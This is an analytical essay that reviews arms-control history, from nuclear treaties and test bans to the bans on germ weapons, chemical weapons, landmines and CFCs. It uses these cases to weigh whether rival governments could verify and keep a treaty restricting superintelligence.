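The INF treaty is a much better counterexample. At their Geneva summit in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik a year later, but fell out over Reagan's plans for missile defence. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Inspectors watched the destruction and then kept watch outside a missile factory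 in each country.

These missiles were modern, and officers on both sides valued them. The Soviet total included 239 SS-23s, a new type whose range the Soviet military put at 400 km, below the treaty's threshold. Senior Soviet officers resented Gorbachev's decision to include them. General Bernard Rogers, who had just retired as NATO's supreme commander in Europe, publicly opposed giving up the American missiles.

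The agreement was formally in force for 31 years, though Russia may have been violating it for about the last ten. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Moscow of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. The first Trump administration withdrew in 2019, partly because of the alleged violation. It also complained that China, which had never signed the agreement, was free to build the missiles it banned. American officials thus partly agreed with the commenter, who had called these agreements a strategic disaster with regard to China.

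### The end of New START

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By January 2026 they had fallen to 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Advocates of arms control often cite this 83 percent decline.

The reduction in nuclear warheads is mostly due to the end of the Cold War. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, point out that the great bulk of it took place in the 1990s, although officials like to attribute it to recent agreements. The total still falls each year only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use is rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it was 9,745 in January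 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 2025 as the ninth consecutive year of growth.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). He still promised to respect the treaty's limits.

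Both sides said they kept to the limits for the next three years, although there were no inspections. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department later judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but said it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. A few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has more than 1,500. If a small secret lead in AI could prove decisive, an AI treaty would need much tighter checks.

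Before New START expired on 5 February 2026, Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump never accepted, and after the treaty expired one of his officials rejected the offer, calling New START a "bad deal". In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that a treaty with Russia alone made no sense when China was building up without limits and Russia had many shorter-range weapons outside the agreement. China has about 620 warheads, compared with Russia's 4,400 usable ones and America's 3,700, and declines to join, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller.

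This ending fits a structural explanation well. Two rivals accepted a limit while they owned nearly all the weapons, and one of them became less willing to accept it once a third country began to catch up. The stated American objection was about which countries the treaty bound. A desire for superiority may lie behind that objection, but concern about China would explain the evidence from the dispute equally well.

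The limits have partly outlasted the treaty. As of May 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia still indicated that it would keep to them and seemed to be doing so. If it stopped, it could deploy as many as 60 percent more warheads. Loading bombers would take hours or days, but loading submarines could take months and changing the warheads on all its land-based missiles could take years, so other countries would have some time to respond.

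Diplomacy since then has produced little. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for quick talks (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

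There has been more movement between Washington and Beijing. In October, Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement on nuclear war. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called the declaration symbolic. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty two years after making the same statement, so it is too early to say whether the meeting will matter.

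### The halt in nuclear testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the next month set off the largest explosion ever made. Negotiators then tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Because underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The treaty the three countries signed in August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them without inspections. It still allowed underground tests, and the United States conducted most of its tests that way after signing.

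A full halt came after the Cold War. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 was supposed to make the halt permanent, but it can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and India. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 have taken place in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out these recent tests.

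The halt in testing was more of a sacrifice for some countries than for others. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected when Congress restricted testing, because he thought tests kept American weapons safe and reliable. But the United States had already exploded more than 1,000 devices, compared with China's 45, so a general halt preserved an American lead. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. China gave up more because it had far less data, though it finished a last series of tests before it stopped.

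The halt is now in some doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is the one that tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion, so it was unclear what Trump meant. Russia's defence minister responded by advising immediate preparations for full tests. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said the country still observed its moratorium but would have to respond if others tested, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A month later, Washington still had not made clear whether explosive tests would resume, Türkiye Gazetesi reported in *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

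Trump has also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. A country can hide a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock waves that reach distant sensors. The United States imitated such a test in Nevada by setting off conventional explosives in a cavity about 300 metres down. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the aim was to learn to detect the kind of test that China allegedly carries out. Detection and concealment both keep improving, so an AI treaty that relied on a fixed set of checks would probably become easier to evade over time.

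### The spread of the bomb

Limits on existing arsenals differ from efforts to stop new countries from getting the bomb, because most of those countries are weaker than the states pressing them to abstain. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

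Kennedy was warning of what would happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed, so the small number of nuclear-armed states does not show that he was wrong. It also does not prove that the efforts worked, because some countries would never have built a bomb anyway. Scholars have tried to estimate the effect of those efforts statistically, but their results are disputed.

The main effort was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear materials. In exchange, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. That bargain is under strain. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to SIPRI.

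South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. In the 1970s its government feared Soviet-backed forces in the region and was increasingly isolated because of apartheid. By 1989 it had six complete bombs and part of a seventh. It planned to use them for diplomacy. If seriously threatened, it would reveal the bombs privately to Western governments and, if necessary, test one, hoping to force those governments to help.

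F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the programme. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and he wanted to bring the country out of isolation. Some historians also suspect that his government did not want to leave bombs to a black majority government. South Africa took the bombs apart, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and revealed the programme only in 1993. Inspectors therefore had to verify its end after the fact. They compared the records of the uranium enrichment plant with the material still in storage, and found no sign that the government had kept any back.

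South Africa's case shows that a government can give up its most powerful weapons. It is weak evidence that a government would give up weapons it still valued, because de Klerk saw little use for the bombs by the time he had them destroyed.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It told them it had extracted plutonium, which can be used to make bombs, only once and in a small amount. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. The United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon. An attack could have started a war, and Seoul was within range of North Korean guns.

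Instead, the two countries made a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under inspection, and the United States and its partners promised heavy fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze held for eight years. North Korea never finished two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the promised reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of working secretly on enriched uranium, another route to the bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

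Verification largely worked in North Korea, since the inspectors caught the false declaration within months. Enforcement then failed because other governments could not find a penalty both severe enough to change North Korea's mind and safe enough to carry out. Better monitoring of an AI treaty would not solve that problem.

### Unwanted weapons, fear and pressure

One sceptical explanation for much of this history is that states limited only weapons they no longer needed, and so sacrificed little. That explains most of the cuts of the 1990s, when the enemy they had armed against disappeared, and South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. It does not explain why, in 1922, the Americans destroyed new battleships and the Japanese accepted a ratio that their own planners thought unsafe, or why the Soviet Union gave up the SS-23 missile, which its officers wanted to keep.

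Fear of retaliation probably explains why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. It also made reductions easier, because a country that can already destroy its enemy loses little by scrapping its five-thousandth warhead. But both sides had this fear throughout the 1970s, when they were still adding warheads, so it cannot by itself explain why they later destroyed them. Nor does it explain the naval limits of 1922, since no one then thought that a naval war would wipe out both sides.

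The sceptic's argument is strongest where restraint came from pressure on allies. South Korea gave up plans for a bomb in the 1970s after the United States threatened to reconsider its protection, and American officials made Taiwan shut down a reactor in 1988 after a defector exposed its weapons programme. These cases show that a strong state can stop a weaker one that depends on it. Ukraine was not an ally, but it too faced heavy pressure when it handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up less than a working arsenal. In exchange it received assurances about its borders. Russia violated them in 2014 and again in 2022, and any government that considers giving up a powerful technology for a promise of safety will remember that.

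Sweden is harder to dismiss as a client state. It belonged to no alliance, had the skills to build a bomb, and in the 1950s had a supreme commander who wanted one. It dropped the idea in the 1960s, partly because its leaders came to think nuclear weapons would make the country a target. Sweden made a real sacrifice, but its size is uncertain because those leaders may also have counted on American help in a war.

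The Washington Naval Treaty and the INF treaty are clear cases of restraint that required sacrifice, judged by what the governments involved believed at the time. The missile defence treaty is a likely case for the Soviet Union and a weaker one for the United States. The halt in nuclear testing is probably a case for China, while the United States gave up something its government valued but kept its lead. New START is only a modest case, since each side kept enough warheads to destroy the other. The cuts of the 1990s, South Africa's disarmament and the nuclear programmes that the United States shut down in Taiwan and South Korea do not qualify.

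Two clear cases are enough to refute the claim that competitive states never give up weapons they value. But the pause in battleship building lasted only about 15 years and the INF treaty 31 at most, well short of the eighty years hoped for in the supplement to Soares's book. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water has lasted 63 years, but it restricted the countries that signed it much less, because they could still test underground.

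## Case histories: outright bans on weapons and technologies

Most of the naval and nuclear agreements set ceilings, so governments that complied still had battleships or warheads. A ban allows none, which is closer to what Soares wants for superintelligence. Governments have banned several kinds of weapon, and the ban on germ weapons is the best example for both sides of the argument about AI.

### The American renunciation of germ weapons

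On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which spread bacteria, viruses or the poisons that living things make. The United States had worked on them since the Second World War and produced them at a plant in Arkansas. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft released germs miles upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys, infecting many of the animals.

Nixon's advisers gave him several reasons to give up germ weapons. Germs take days to act and drift with the weather, so no commander could plan a battle around them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, argued that germ weapons were cheap and that American research was showing poorer countries how to kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb. He thought this could only hurt a country that already had nuclear weapons.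 The public was uneasy too, after nerve gas from an army test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

A competitive leader could accept all of these arguments, because a strong country gains when everyone gives up a cheap weapon and keeps the expensive ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, still wanted to keep an offensive capability. Given what leaders and soldiers believed at the time, the renunciation was a modest sacrifice.

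More surprisingly, Nixon asked for nothing in return. He acted before any treaty existed and without a promise from Moscow. Nixon (1969) supported the principles of a British draft treaty and said that American intelligence agencies would go on watching other countries' programmes. Leitenberg (2014), a co-author of the standard history of the Soviet programme, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses.

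### A convention without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Britain's draft of the treaty would have banned research on these weapons and allowed inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

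At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did much of the work. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were on standby for war and could have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them.

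Outsiders saw signs of this. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed tainted meat, but the United States concluded that the outbreak had started at a germ weapons facility, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts. Much firmer evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

In the spring of 1990, the American and British governments formally asked Moscow to end its biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, took a draft of the Soviet denial to the foreign ministry. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), the deputy foreign minister told Alibek he knew none of the denial was true. Over the following year, Western leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev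 knew about the programme but kept denying that it existed.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and promised to shut the programme down, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts. That September Russia agreed to let the Americans and British into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid helped convert the Biopreparat sites to civilian work, and foreigners could visit those sites, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to them in 2014.

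Gorbachev's record is hard to explain by human nature. While he ruled, the Soviet Union kept an illegal germ weapons programme but accepted American inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty. One difference is that missiles are easy to count, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Leitenberg also points to Gorbachev's weakness at home, where military officials habitually lied to him and he relied on hardliners to stay in power in 1990 and 1991.

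Soviet leaders had some reason to think the Americans were cheating, and that belief would be a structural explanation for their own cheating. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent working for the Americans told Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this deception in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to break the treaty. He thinks a small group of senior scientists, officers and defence-industry officials kept the Soviet programme going.

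If he is right, the security dilemma does not explain much of this case. Proponents of the biological argument could cite the case as evidence, but it fits their theory only loosely. Soviet sprayers and bombs could not have carried the germs to any part of the United States except Alaska, so the programme would have been an odd way to dominate the main rival. It seems at least as likely that a few powerful people were protecting their institutes and budgets.

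### What each side can take from it

A sceptic can cite this case as evidence against restraint. The United States disarmed, while the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover for what FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. The Soviet Union kept up the deception for about two decades, even with dozens of sites to hide. A government could likewise hide forbidden AI research in ordinary companies and universities, although a giant data centre would be harder to disguise.

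Defenders of treaties can point out that the United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal, even though it accused the Soviet Union of cheating during the 1980s and had strong proof by 1990. Its renunciation has lasted 57 years, much longer than the pause in battleship building or the 1987 missile treaty. Russian officials dispute that the renunciation has held. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories worldwide, but he offered no documented proof, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026).

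The United States did not return to biological weapons when the Soviet Union cheated on the ban, which disproves the claim that states always copy a rival who cheats. But the United States had nuclear weapons, and a stock of anthrax could not have given the Soviet Union control of the world. Some governments may think a secret lead in AI could give a rival that control. The American example therefore doesn't show what states would do if the cheating might be decisive.

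The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no inspectors. Negotiators worked on a system of checks for six years, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Governments are trying again before a conference in 2027. In September, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that they had five days of negotiations left to agree on recommendations on seven topics, including verification. The State Department still has concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025).

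### Chemical weapons

Governments first tried to ban poison gas in 1899, when Germany, France and others promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread it. In April 1915 the German army opened cylinders of chlorine at Ypres and let the wind carry the gas. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Gas killed about 90,000 people before the war ended. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still own them.

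The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans ownership too. It also has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the OPCW, they stay at a destruction plant while it operates, watch the work on cameras and check the plant's records. Eight countries declared stocks totalling 72,304 tonnes, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin.

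Some governments thought chemical weapons useful. Iraq had used gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s with considerable effect. The United States at first wanted to keep 2 percent of its stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and President George H. W. Bush dropped that condition only in 1991. By then Congress had already ordered the army to destroy its older munitions, so the American sacrifice was real but not large.

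Syria's case shows that inspectors can verify what a government declares much more easily than they can find what it hides. In August 2013 the Syrian army fired sarin rockets into suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people, and by some counts more than 1,400. Under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and listed 26 sites. Ships took away 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* reported that the OPCW had declared the work complete.

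Assad had held back some weapons, and his forces kept using sarin and chlorine against Syrians. The other members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, a penalty they had never imposed before. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. According to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), the OPCW announced in May 2026 that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found, and it has reason to believe that Assad's government used about 100 more sites than it declared.

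Russia finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons in 2017. A year later, Russian operatives used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from it. The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* also accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Five European governments say that Russia killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a poison from dart frogs. They based this on laboratory tests of samples from his body, according to FDD's *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026). Russia denies all these charges.

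Penalties for a great power have been mild. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time to win a seat on the OPCW's governing council, as TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reported. It received 46 votes, down from 65 in 2023. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government has ever done so. The OPCW is also short of money because members, above all the United States, have not paid their dues on time, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

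This ban has worked fairly well. Chemical weapons have killed and injured many people since 1997, but nobody has fought with them on the scale of the First World War or the war between Iran and Iraq. Even the violators deny what they did. A ban on superintelligence with a similar record would be a failure if Soares is right that one violation could kill everyone.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

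By 1995 armies could make portable lasers that would permanently blind soldiers. A Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the US Army was developing another that fitted on a rifle. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but it changed its policy that September and soon cancelled the rifle laser. In October governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed specifically to cause permanent blindness. No army had yet widely used such weapons, and no inspectors check compliance with the ban.

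Treaty advocates like the example of blinding laser weapons because governments banned them early. But governments gave up little by doing so. Their armies could usually shoot any soldier they could have blinded, and they kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Governments would find a ban on superintelligence harder to accept, because many of them hope that more capable AI will help with almost everything they do.

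The landmine treaty required a much greater sacrifice from some of its members. It came into force in 1999 and gained more than 160 members, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, which shares a land border of more than 1,300 km with Russia, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines that its soldiers had counted on to slow an invasion.

Then Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid enormous minefields there. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. The three Baltic countries' withdrawals took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a country at war withdraw until the fighting ends.

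A structural explanation fits these departures best. Estonia neither wants superiority over Russia nor could achieve it. The countries that left feared a neighbour that had never accepted the ban, and they gave six months' notice instead of cheating. Most members, which face no such threat, have stayed. An AI treaty that left out one of the leading powers would probably be fragile in the same way, because its members could keep to it only as long as they did not fear the excluded power too much.

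### Restraint without a treaty

Governments have sometimes shown mutual restraint without a formal agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives neutron bombs, anti-satellite weapons and certain kinds of bayonet as examples. It also lists early-twentieth-century rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas that broke down in wartime, even though governments had genuinely wanted them to work.

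The neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and causes less blast damage, is a weak example of restraint. President Jimmy Carter put off producing it in 1978 after protests in Europe. His successor, Ronald Reagan, ordered production three years later, and the United States built several hundred, which it stored at home and scrapped after the Cold War. The restraint was mostly in keeping the weapon out of Europe, where NATO had meant to use it against Soviet tanks.

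Restraint in testing weapons against satellites has not held up well either. Russia blew up one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021, and the debris forced astronauts on the International Space Station to take shelter. The United States promised in 2022 to stop such tests, and several dozen countries have since made the same promise, but Russia and China have not. Informal restraint is easy to start because nobody has to negotiate a text, but this also means that a government that abandons it breaks no agreement.

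### Two bans that were not arms races

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the favourite example of people who think the world can give up a technology. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part. A country in that position should act whatever others do, so the online commenter was right that this was not an arms race.

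The protocol's design is still useful. Members worried that factories would move to countries that stayed out, so they banned trade in CFCs with non-members. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing most of the market, so the decision resembled a stag hunt. Rich members also paid poorer ones to switch. The ban survived cheating, too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and air measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell.

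Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the DNA of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it.

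The commenter attributed this restraint to the technology's difficulty, which is at least partly right. Edits can hit the wrong part of the genome, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. No army expects to gain much from editing embryos, because the children would take two decades to grow up. The real test of this restraint will come if editing becomes safe and parents want it, and in 2025 American start-ups announced that they would work towards that. Detection is also a problem, because most of the world learned of He Jiankui's experiment only after the twins were born.

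### Were these bans cheap?

Sceptics object that governments ban only what they do not need or cannot yet build. This is true of CFCs and gene editing, and mostly true of blinding lasers. It is partly true of the American germ weapons, since Nixon thought nuclear weapons would serve the same purpose better.

The objection that states give up only weapons they consider useless fails for landmines, because Finland gave up a weapon that its army had planned to use against a much stronger neighbour. Chemical weapons are a mixed case. The Soviet germ weapons programme is also evidence against the objection, since a superpower would hardly have spent two decades lying to protect something it thought worthless. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the country that most wanted germ weapons was the one that cheated, and that Finland left the landmine treaty when it felt it needed mines again. None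 of these bans is as clear a case of lasting sacrifice as the 1922 naval treaty or the 1987 missile treaty, although several have lasted longer than either.

If a weapon is easiest to ban while the technology is immature, before armies have built their plans around it, governments have a reason to act early. No army depends on superintelligence yet, because nobody has built it. But companies have already invested enormous sums in trying to build it, so the easiest time for a ban may have passed.

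### What lasting bans have in common

Brundage and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of arms control, think it is more likely to succeed when there is a clear line between what is forbidden and what is allowed, when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, when states can check on one another and when few states have to agree. The Montreal Protocol suggests adding substitutes, meaning something else that does much the same job. The six bans compare as follows:

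| Ban | Low military value? | Clear line? | Stigma? | Checks? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Blurred, since defensive research is legal | Strong | No inspectors | Nuclear weapons |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate value | Mostly | Strong | Inspectors | Conventional and nuclear weapons |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Fairly clear | Strong | No inspectors | Ordinary firearms |
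| Landmines | No, for countries that fear invasion | Yes | Strong in most member countries | Members' reports and outside monitors | Partial: artillery and anti-vehicle mines |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Weak | Trade records and air measurements | Other chemicals |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes, for now | Yes | Strong | Weak | Embryo screening |

Every case had some kind of substitute, and nearly every case had strong stigma, but inspectors were less common. A ban can evidently last for decades without inspectors, but some members may not comply with it, as happened with the germ weapons convention.

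A competitive disposition would predict two of these conditions. Leaders who want to stay ahead should be willing to give up a weapon that does not help them win, or one they have a better alternative to. Nixon's decision fits this well. Such leaders should care much less about a clear line or checks, which matter mainly to governments that would keep an agreement if they could trust the others to do the same. Those two conditions fit the structural explanation better.

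It is harder to say whether stigma supports or weakens the biological argument. Governments that cared only about power would not give up a useful weapon because people found it disgusting. But competitive people also seek status, and a leader who wants to be admired may avoid a weapon that would disgrace him. The denials from Moscow and Damascus suggest that even violators care about disgrace. Disgust at poison and disease may also have evolved, in which case human nature contributed to these bans.

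Superintelligence does poorly on most of the list. Governments expect it to be valuable, experts cannot say exactly where it begins, and few people regard building it as shameful. Brundage and colleagues doubted that broad bans on AI could succeed, because it has so many uses, but thought that bans on particular military uses might. They also noted that computer chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track, which could help them check compliance. The most promising substitute is the narrower AI that Soares would keep, such as drug-discovery systems. That would satisfy a government that wants cures and economic growth, but not one that wants superintelligence to dominate its rivals.

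## Statistical studies of arms control and treaties

Case histories can show that states have given up weapons they valued, but not how often. Historians write about the treaties that governments signed and seldom about those that nobody proposed. The choice of cases can make restraint look either normal or hopeless. It is harder to bias the results this way when counting agreements or comparing countries that joined a treaty with countries that stayed out, although both methods have their own problems.

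### How often rivals agree

Arms races waste money. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2 percent of everything it produced, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019). If two rivals expect to be evenly matched at the end of a race, they could agree to stay evenly matched now and save the money. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely do this, but they assume such agreements are rare rather than counting them.

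Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) lists about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war". Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones, agreements between countries on fairly good terms, and limits that a victor imposed on a defeated enemy, as in the Treaty of Versailles. Agreements in which evenly matched rivals gave up something they valued are presumably much rarer.

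To turn this count into a rate, we need to know how many chances for agreement there were. Two hundred states make 19,900 pairs, and most of them, such as Bolivia and Latvia, have no arms race to stop. Arms control is very rare as a share of all those pairs, but it looks fairly common as a share of the few great arms races of the past century. Vaynman's dataset rightly includes pairs of states that reached no agreement, but researchers still have to decide which pairs were rivals with something to limit.

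### Inspections that expose too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because inspectors learn more than whether a country is cheating. A team that checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, which Coe and Vaynman consider incomplete because a government can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

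They work this out in a model of two states. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance λ of getting the forbidden weapon in any one period, and that trying costs it *k*. If the attempt fails, inspectors detect it with probability τ. Getting the weapon is worth *G* more to the cheat than being punished, and *S* is the benefit of the agreement that it would lose. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the state can be relied on to comply if:

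[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

With made-up values of 0.1 for λ, 50 for *G*, 10 for *S* and 1 for *k*, inspectors have to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If λ, the chance of quick success, doubles to 0.2, they have to detect about 88 percent. A weapon that a country can build quickly therefore needs much closer inspection than one that takes years.

Suppose inspections must detect at least a third of attempts, and would tempt the inspecting side to attack only if they detected at least 60 percent. Any detection rate between those two figures will support an agreement. If the temptation to attack starts at 20 percent, no detection rate will support one.

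In the model, when inspections reveal no secrets useful to the other side, an agreement is possible however great the temptation to cheat, even if the weapon would be decisive. If inspectors could see everything, a state that broke the agreement would have no more of a head start than it would have had without the agreement, and both sides would save the cost of racing until then. This result assumes that near-perfect inspection is possible, which *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* denies for AI research.

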